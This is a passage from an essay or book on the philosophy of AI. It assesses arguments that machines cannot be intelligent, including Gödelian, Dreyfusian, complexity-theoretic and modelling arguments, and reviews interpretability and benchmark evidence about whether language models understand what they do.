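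2. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F).
3. That is exactly what G(F) means. So if F is consistent, G(F) is true.

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this result to argue that minds are not machines. A computer that produces mathematical truths by following a program can prove only what some formal system F proves, so it can't prove G(F). A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true, so she can do something the computer can't. Since the same argument applies to every computer, Lucas concluded that her mind is not a computer.

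Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. The mathematician is ahead of the computer only if she knows that F is consistent. She may well know this about a simple system of arithmetic, but Lucas's argument requires her to know it about a system that matches everything she could ever prove, and nobody knows how to check that. Even experts get much simpler cases wrong. In 1902 the logician Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from logical axioms when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

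Penrose, who revived the argument, tried to avoid having to inspect F. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that she is F.
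3. So she knows that G(F′) is true.
4. But F′ can't prove G(F′), although it should contain everything she can work out on that assumption. So F doesn't capture her reasoning after all.

Here the questionable knowledge comes in at step 2. Mathematicians publish false proofs, and a mathematician's trust in her own reasoning doesn't prove that it is sound. If she were a consistent machine of the kind Penrose describes, she could not prove its soundness, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

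Wikipedia's *Penrose–Lucas argument* notes that Turing had already discussed the argument in the late 1940s to refute it. In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, he accepted that every machine of this kind will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, so he thought they had little reason to feel superior when a machine did. He added that defeating one machine with a question does not mean defeating all machines, since another might answer it correctly. In a 1947 lecture he had also observed that the theorems limit only machines that never make mistakes, and set no limit on how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

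That observation applies to language models. A model that writes proofs also writes some false ones, so the claims it produces are not the theorems of any consistent system. Lucas responded to the point about human error by arguing that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system will prove anything. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction.

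The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists several other objections. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." It is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that the rest of us have a mental power Lucas lacked. Paul Benacerraf argued that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one, in which case she could never write down her own Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems no human mind could ever solve.

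*A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse" and separates it from the speculation by Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that the brain is a quantum computer. That speculation wouldn't rescue the argument, because a quantum computer can solve some problems faster than an ordinary one but can't compute anything that an ordinary one couldn't compute eventually. Penrose therefore also needs a physical process that no computer could simulate, and his main reason for believing in one is the argument from Gödel's theorem.

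### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that this could not work, because most of what people know is not in that form.

A program like Schank's has a script for restaurants that covers ordering, eating and paying, but not a fire alarm or a waiter who turns out to be the customer's brother. Programmers can add rules for these cases, but each rule helps only when it is relevant, so the program needs further rules for deciding when to apply it, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they don't start with rules. They have bodies, needs and habits, so some things in a situation strike them as important and they never think about most of the others. He regarded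 this ability as know-how, more like riding a bicycle than believing a list of facts.

He and his brother Stuart described how people acquire such skills. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the traffic ahead without consulting a rule. On this view, if you ask experts for their rules, they give you something like the ones they followed as beginners. This would be a serious problem for programs like MYCIN, whose rules came from interviews with doctors.

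Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based AI. He expected programs that succeeded in small, well-defined domains to fail in ordinary life, and on the whole they did. Starting in 1984, the Cyc project spent decades entering millions of common-sense facts and rules by hand without producing a system that had common sense. Landgrebe and Smith, who make their own case against machine intelligence in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), agree that he was right about this kind of AI from the beginning. His doubts about computer chess held up less well. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, though it did so by examining around 200 million positions a second rather than by sensing which moves matter, as a human player does.

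Learned networks escape the regress of rules. In a language model, training sets the parameters that determine which earlier words are relevant to the next one, so nobody has to write rules for this. The computer still follows exact rules when it adds and multiplies, just as neurons presumably obey exact laws, but Dreyfus's regress concerns rules about things like restaurants, not rules for arithmetic.

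Dreyfus had more hope for networks than for rules, but he doubted that networks would generalise as people do. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body like ours that could get hurt. Otherwise it would group things in ways that seem pointless to us. Language models count against this, at least where the task is conversation. A model told about a user's broken leg can work out that a fourth-floor flat without a lift is a bad idea, although the model has no body. This is probably because people with bodies wrote its training text, which reflects what matters to them. So Dreyfus may have been right that a sense of relevance comes from having a body, but wrong that each system needs its own body to acquire that sense.

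His objection is stronger for physical skills, where robots have lagged behind chatbots. But driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, and driving was one of the Dreyfus brothers' own examples. The cars have bodies of a sort, but they have no needs and feel no pain when damaged.

Some critics draw a stronger conclusion from the same ideas. *Artificial Intelligence? I think not!* (2024), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, quotes Dreyfus's description of intelligence as "knowing one's way around in the world" and concludes that algorithms have no intelligence because they have no body and no world. This argument defines intelligence as requiring a body, so no achievement by a machine without one could count against it.

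### A proof that learning is too hard

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human cognition may be a form of computation. If so, some program behaves as people do. They argue that nobody could find it, or even a rough approximation to it, by training a system on data.

They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also has perfect data, consisting of as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

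$$P(\text{A acts as a person might}) \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

- $P$ is the probability that A does something a person might do, in a situation drawn at random from the same distribution as her examples. Each situation is written as a string of $n$ bits.
- $c$ is how often a random choice of behaviour would be human-like. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them, it is 1%.
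- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which A has to beat chance. It can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed number $d$.

Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, either. Her method only needs a reasonable probability of finding such a program.

The Ingenia Theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. If the time doubled with each extra bit, for example, a situation of 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text, would take about $10^{90}$ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

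The proof works by showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard:

1. In that problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. You know that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.
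3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. You could then test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program. If it clearly beat guessing, you would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. So Ingenia has no such method.

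Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a human mind but goes wrong in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 3. Ingenia wanted a method for learning human behaviour, but the proof uses it on strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings and labels. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Computer scientists already knew a very similar result. For instance, nobody could learn to predict labels that came from a good cryptographic function, but human behaviour has not been shown to resemble such a function.

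Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, because the mathematics uses nothing specific to human behaviour. Yet neural networks learned to do that more than a decade ago. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

The networks succeeded partly because their design gave them built-in leanings, called inductive biases, that suited photographs. Children presumably have inductive biases too. They learn to behave like the people around them from limited experience, which they couldn't do if learning human behaviour were as hard as learning an arbitrary function. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years finding those biases and that engineers may never find suitable ones. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove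 that engineers will fail.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the proof requires, since people can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for such tasks, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

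Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that actual systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to believe of language models. A program that chose its words at random would produce gibberish, whereas models regularly reply as a person might. The theorem's defenders can reply that it concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex, so no particular success contradicts it, but then it doesn't show that any particular system fails either. The theorem also concerns human-like behaviour rather than intelligence. A system could solve problems flexibly in ways no person would, and developers already train models on whether their answers are right as well as on human examples.

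### Does general intelligence have a goal?

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that artificial general intelligence is impossible for a simpler reason. He defended this view in January 2026 in a debate with Simon Rippon, his colleague at the Central European University, which the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported in *Kann KI denken?* ("Can AI think?"). The slides from an earlier talk, *What can philosophy tell us?* (Crane 2024), set out the argument. Recognising faces, playing Go and responding to a prompt all have goals. Without a goal, nothing would count as success or failure, so nobody could train a machine. But nobody in AI has any idea what the goal of general intelligence is. Crane argued in the debate that without a goal, there can be no program for general intelligence.

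Rippon replied that engineers now train such systems with feedback, as in reinforcement learning, instead of programming them step by step. He said engineers only need to recognise intelligent behaviour, not define intelligence exactly. He thought general intelligence might result as computers combine language, logic and vision. Crane warned against a purely behaviourist view and stressed how human cognition differs. Rippon answered that much of human intelligence is unconscious too, which makes it harder to distinguish thinking from simulating it.

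Reinforcement learning doesn't fully answer Crane, because feedback also needs a standard of success. A better answer is that the goal of training can differ from the ability that results. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and it produced humans, who can do algebra. Similarly, developers trained language models to predict text, which is a definite goal, and got systems that could also translate and write programs.

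Crane's example of responding to a prompt is also a problem for him, because a prompt can set almost any goal. A user may ask for a proof, then a menu, then advice about a family conflict. Each task has its own standard of success, and a machine that did well at nearly all such tasks, including unfamiliar ones, would be intelligent by the working definition. Legg and Hutter express a similar idea as a formula.

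Crane's more recent work suggests that he isn't really describing a limit on machines. In his abstracts in *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026*, Crane (2026) says that every computation involves a specific task, but also that "intelligence" doesn't name a mental capacity. He says we use the word to evaluate how someone exercises other capacities, as when we call a chess move intelligent. In *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, he adds that, in a certain sense, intelligence doesn't exist as a psychological category. If so, humans don't have general intelligence in the sense he denies to machines. In *Against Intelligence*, Crane (2026) prefers to ask what tasks computers can perform, and his argument from goals sets no limit on the answer.

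### Complex systems

Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, also think engineers would have to specify something that they can't. For Crane it is a goal, and for them it is a mathematical model. Their argument runs:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To do this, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
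3. The brain is a complex system, like the Earth's climate.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person.

They compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they say that engineers could not even match a crow's cognitive performance. Smith thought that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

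Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to several of these steps. AI researchers usually want a system that does what the mind does, not a copy of the brain, and an imperfect model may be good enough. People aren't perfect drivers, for example, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as well as they do. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of model fail, not that every possible kind must fail.

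Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require perfection, saying that nobody knows how to model a complex system like the brain at any level of exactness. But forecasters can't predict the atmosphere exactly either, and their forecasts are still useful. The more basic problem is that Landgrebe and Smith assume engineers must be able to predict a mind before they can build one. Developers train networks without a model of the brain, and often can't predict what the finished network will do. Landgrebe and Smith also consider and reject ways of building intelligence without emulating humans, but the success of trained networks makes that rejection much harder to defend.

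They also made a prediction that we can check. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". They gave three reasons:

- What someone says next depends on much more than the previous remark, so no known type of mathematical model fits.
- Conversations vary so much that there could never be enough data to train a machine.
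- Much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine can't work it out from the words alone.

None of these prevented machines from learning to converse. Language models take account of thousands of earlier words, generalise to conversations nobody has had before, and often work out what a user has left unsaid. Landgrebe and Smith wanted a machine that could discuss an open-ended variety of topics without people having to make special efforts because it was a machine. The best models now come close to this standard in typed conversation, and probably meet it for most everyday purposes. In 2022 Smith described the convincing outputs of GPT-3, an early language model, as "clever parlor tricks" because they came mixed with embarrassing errors. Later models still make errors, as people do, but they can also repair large computer programs, which is hard to dismiss as a parlour trick.

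### What performance can refute

The performance of AI in 2026 can refute claims about what machines will do. It has refuted the prediction about dialogue, except on a very demanding reading of "human dialogue". Dreyfus expected that networks without human bodies would not generalise in human ways, and this looks wrong for much of language. Claims about robots and crows are still open, but future machines could refute them too.

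The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument of the first and holds that language models understand nothing, however surprising their replies. If a critic would say this about any conversation a machine could have, the claim is about what the conversation amounts to, and no performance can refute it. The critic then needs an argument about what understanding is, like Searle's, and can no longer rely on the machine's failures.

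The conjectures that AI proved in 2026 don't contradict the Lucas-Penrose argument. Gödel's theorem never ruled out those proofs, since a computer that worked through every possible proof in an ordinary formal system would eventually reach any theorem of that system. The new proofs do weaken a belief that made the argument attractive, that finding a deep proof takes a kind of insight no computation could supply. But they don't change the problem Turing left the argument with, which is that a mathematician can't show that her own reasoning is consistent.

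## What do the insides of language models show about understanding?

Correct answers alone don't show whether a system works them out or retrieves them, which is why Block's lookup table was a problem for behaviourists. Researchers can check this in a neural network by reading every parameter, recording every intermediate value, and changing any of these to see what happens to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, has explained only a small part of what large models do, but it has explained a few tiny networks almost completely.

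### A network that learned to add

The best-understood example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that does addition on a loop. On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. On a loop of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 55 + 71 is 13, the remainder when you divide 126 by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to give this remainder for any two numbers on the loop. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

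A lookup table for this task needs 12,769 entries, and one built from the training examples would be missing 70% of them. At first the network behaved much like that smaller table. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

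By then the network was treating each number as a position on a circle. Adding becomes turning, and the remainder takes care of itself, because 55 steps followed by 71 more end up at position 13. The network uses several circles at once, which turn at different speeds. On circle $k$, each step is an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the procedure is:

1. Turn each input into an angle, $\alpha = w_k a$ for the first and $\beta = w_k b$ for the second, and represent each angle by two waves, its sine and its cosine.
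2. Multiply and combine these to get the sine and cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. Compare the result with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

4. Add up these values over all the circles, and answer with the $c$ that has the highest total.

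A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If $c$ is correct, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so every circle gives 1. The network in the main experiment relied on five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, they score three of the candidates as follows, if we give all the circles equal weight:

| Circle | c = 13 (correct) | c = 14 | c = 21 |
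|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On circle 14, 13 and 21 fall at almost the same point, because eight steps at its speed make almost exactly one full turn. Circles 35 and 52 rule 21 out.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. When they replaced the network's scores with this formula, its error on unseen questions fell slightly. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

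They also found that the circles had formed gradually while the network still held its memorised answers, so for a time it contained both a partial table and a general procedure. Accuracy jumped when training, which penalised large parameters, cleared the memorised answers away. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change the mechanism a network uses for the same problem, so nobody could have identified this network's mechanism from its correct answers alone.

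This shows that training on examples can produce more than a store of examples. It doesn't show that the network understands addition, since a pocket calculator also adds by a compact procedure and few people think it understands anything.

### Boards, bridges and capitals

Researchers have also looked for internal models of things outside the network. An early experiment used the board game Othello, in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the model made legal moves even in games that followed an opening Li's team had withheld from training. A quarter of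 all possible games follow that opening.

Li's team then trained probes, small separate networks, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal values. The best were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but simple probes failed, so a sceptic could say that the information about the board was too tangled to count as a representation. Neel Nanda and others then found that simple probes work almost perfectly if they classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The most convincing evidence is that when researchers altered the model's internal record of a square, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Towards the end of a game it seemed to rely on this record less, perhaps because shortcuts are enough once few squares are left.

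Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, whereas a chatbot must handle almost any topic. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity, or "feature", that was strongest when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature influenced the model's answers and didn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

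*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by another Anthropic team, traces how such features combine to produce particular answers. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both inference and a memorised shortcut.

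Its method for addition was stranger. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from them, separately from learning to add. The mismatch is a good reason not to trust models' explanations of their own workings, but a poor reason to deny that the model can add, since people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer.

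The team said their method, which analyses a simplified copy of the model, gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but not how much of a model's behaviour they explain.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from a common view in the theory of knowledge that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each requiring a particular mechanism.

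| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | Learned links between features, or an internal record that the model updates | Where the bridge is; the Othello board |
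| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit, meaning a group of components that carries out a general procedure | Addition on a loop |

On this account, we should ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than whether the model as a whole understands, because the same model may reproduce one passage from memory, answer a second question from a crude association and work out a third answer with a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz think this mix of mechanisms is an important difference from human minds. Even when a model has a good procedure, simpler shortcuts often keep running alongside it, as the link from Dallas to Austin did.

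The proposal is useful because it makes claims about understanding testable, but calculators are a problem for it. The addition network reaches the highest level although it doesn't know what numbers are for, and a calculator carries out an equally general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure by compressing thousands of separate facts, while engineers built the calculator's procedure into it. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why understanding should depend on how a system got its procedure. A better reply might be that a system understands addition only if its procedure is connected to much else, such as counting, money and the ability to spot a wrong sum. A network trained only on remainders can't meet that condition, though a language model might.

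Using a principle is also different from finding one. The addition circuit stopped changing when training ended, so it doesn't show whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it straight away.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict very well without having the understanding we would expect behind its predictions. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

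They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that already represented masses and distances in the right way should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers used software to find a formula that fitted the predictions, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

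Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. Their models nearly always made legal moves, but when they adapted to new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to have learned enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not always the whole board. Still, after further training to judge which colour had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't.

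A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), explains why the orbit model failed. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started with no information about which points in space were close together. It learned this only partly, and without distances it couldn't recover a law about distance. The researchers gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Models given 100 earlier positions still didn't find Newton's law. Their internal values almost perfectly encoded the dimensions of an ellipse, the shape Kepler used to describe orbits. When a model was given only the last two positions, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly instead.

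The Keplerian models also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction therefore favoured the description that predicted best, even though the Newtonian one explains more. A model that only fits ellipses can't work out what would happen if the sun lost half its mass, but it has found something true and general about orbits. Kepler didn't know Newton's law either, and we wouldn't say he understood nothing about the planets.

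Vafa's team also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. All three models could have produced Newton's law on request, but they didn't apply it here.

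### Defining without applying

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues studied this gap between stating a concept and applying it. They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and consistent, so a few well-chosen questions can expose them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake when defining, writing or judging one. If a model's misunderstandings are different from people's, it could pass the same questions without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

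"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

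In another test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem entirely, though. When the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time.

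These failures are serious, but the claim that no person would fail in a similar way is harder to accept. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that many of the failures people cite against models have close human parallels, including knowing a rule and applying it inconsistently. The models in the main test also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

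A failure doesn't always show what a model lacks, either. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could say that the person would expect chocolate. But it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent, which seemed to show that it couldn't track beliefs at all. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared if they spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, so in those cases the model had lacked this fact about bags.

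### The longest puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

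On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve such problems.

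Critics objected to the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test confused solving a puzzle with listing every move, and a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. In tests the critics called preliminary, several models nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program that would print the moves. But this version is also a poor test of reasoning, because the puzzle is well known and many textbooks include programs that solve it.

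A year later, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Again, accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers expected real reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took the sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching.

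Their own formula suggests otherwise, because a solver who understood the method perfectly but occasionally slipped would also seem to collapse. If a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect solution with $n$ discs is about $p^{2^n-1}$. If $p$ is 99.9%, which would be very good for a person working without notes, the chance of success is 77% with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve.

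The differences between puzzles are better evidence against the models. Some models could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at other puzzles with much shorter solutions. This is partly because the Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any decisions once you know the method, while the other puzzles require a search. But a model that had learned a general way to search should have been able to solve the puzzles with short solutions. Utsho and colleagues similarly found that doing well at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others, as we would expect if the models had learned separate skills.

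### What a mechanism can settle

Looking inside a model can settle whether it stored an answer or worked it out, at least in the few cases researchers have traced. It can also help predict how the model will behave. Someone who knew that the addition network used circles could be confident in its answers to sums that weren't in its training data. They could also guess where an orbit model would go wrong if they knew it fitted ellipses.

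But suppose two people have studied the addition network and agree about every parameter. One says it understands addition on a loop, because it has found what connects 12,769 facts. The other says it understands nothing, because it can't count apples or because it has no experiences. They expect the same behaviour from it, so no further experiment on the network will settle their disagreement, which is about what to call understanding.

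Some standards are still better than others, and one way to test a standard is to apply it to people. If understanding a rule means never misapplying it, hardly anyone understands any rule. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* notes that how well people reason logically depends heavily on what the problem is about. A standard that rules out shortcuts would exclude experienced doctors and chess players. Requiring experience, or a connection between words and things, doesn't obviously exclude people in this way, but those requirements need separate arguments, which a diagram of a model's circuits can't provide.

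Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, avoids part of the dispute by separating functional understanding from the human kind, and competence at a task from being an agent with beliefs and desires. Lin recommends saying which tasks a system performs reliably. This advice fits the evidence, because the same model can infer Austin by way of Texas and then fail to find a rhyme. We should therefore be careful about generalising from either result. We can usually assume that a person who explains a rule well can also use it, but we have to check whether a language model can.

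## Why do machine successes stop counting as intelligence?

Lin's advice to name the tasks a system performs reliably leaves out the word "intelligence". People who still use the word have often stopped applying it to a task once a machine could do it well. Gonçalves describes this habit, the AI effect, as assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassifying the task once they succeed. If critics drop every test that a machine passes, no machine can ever satisfy them. But people drop tests for different reasons, and the usual sayings about the AI effect treat several of these reasons as one.

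### Tesler's saying

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields soon absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with the problems nobody had solved yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different complaint in Wired magazine in 2002, that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people decide it is just computation.

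The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives "Tesler's Theorem" as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler objects in his *CV* that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

Hofstadter's version is about a research field, and it could be true just because researchers move on to new problems. Tesler's own version is about intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something else. He thought they did the same with animals.

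*AI Evaluation* (2014) traces part of the AI effect to how researchers choose their problems. McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, but most research better fits Minsky's definition, which is making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A machine can meet Minsky's definition without meeting McCarthy's by doing the task in a way that takes no general intelligence. People then often stop regarding the task as an AI problem. On this account, the effect can occur without any prejudice against machines.

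### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

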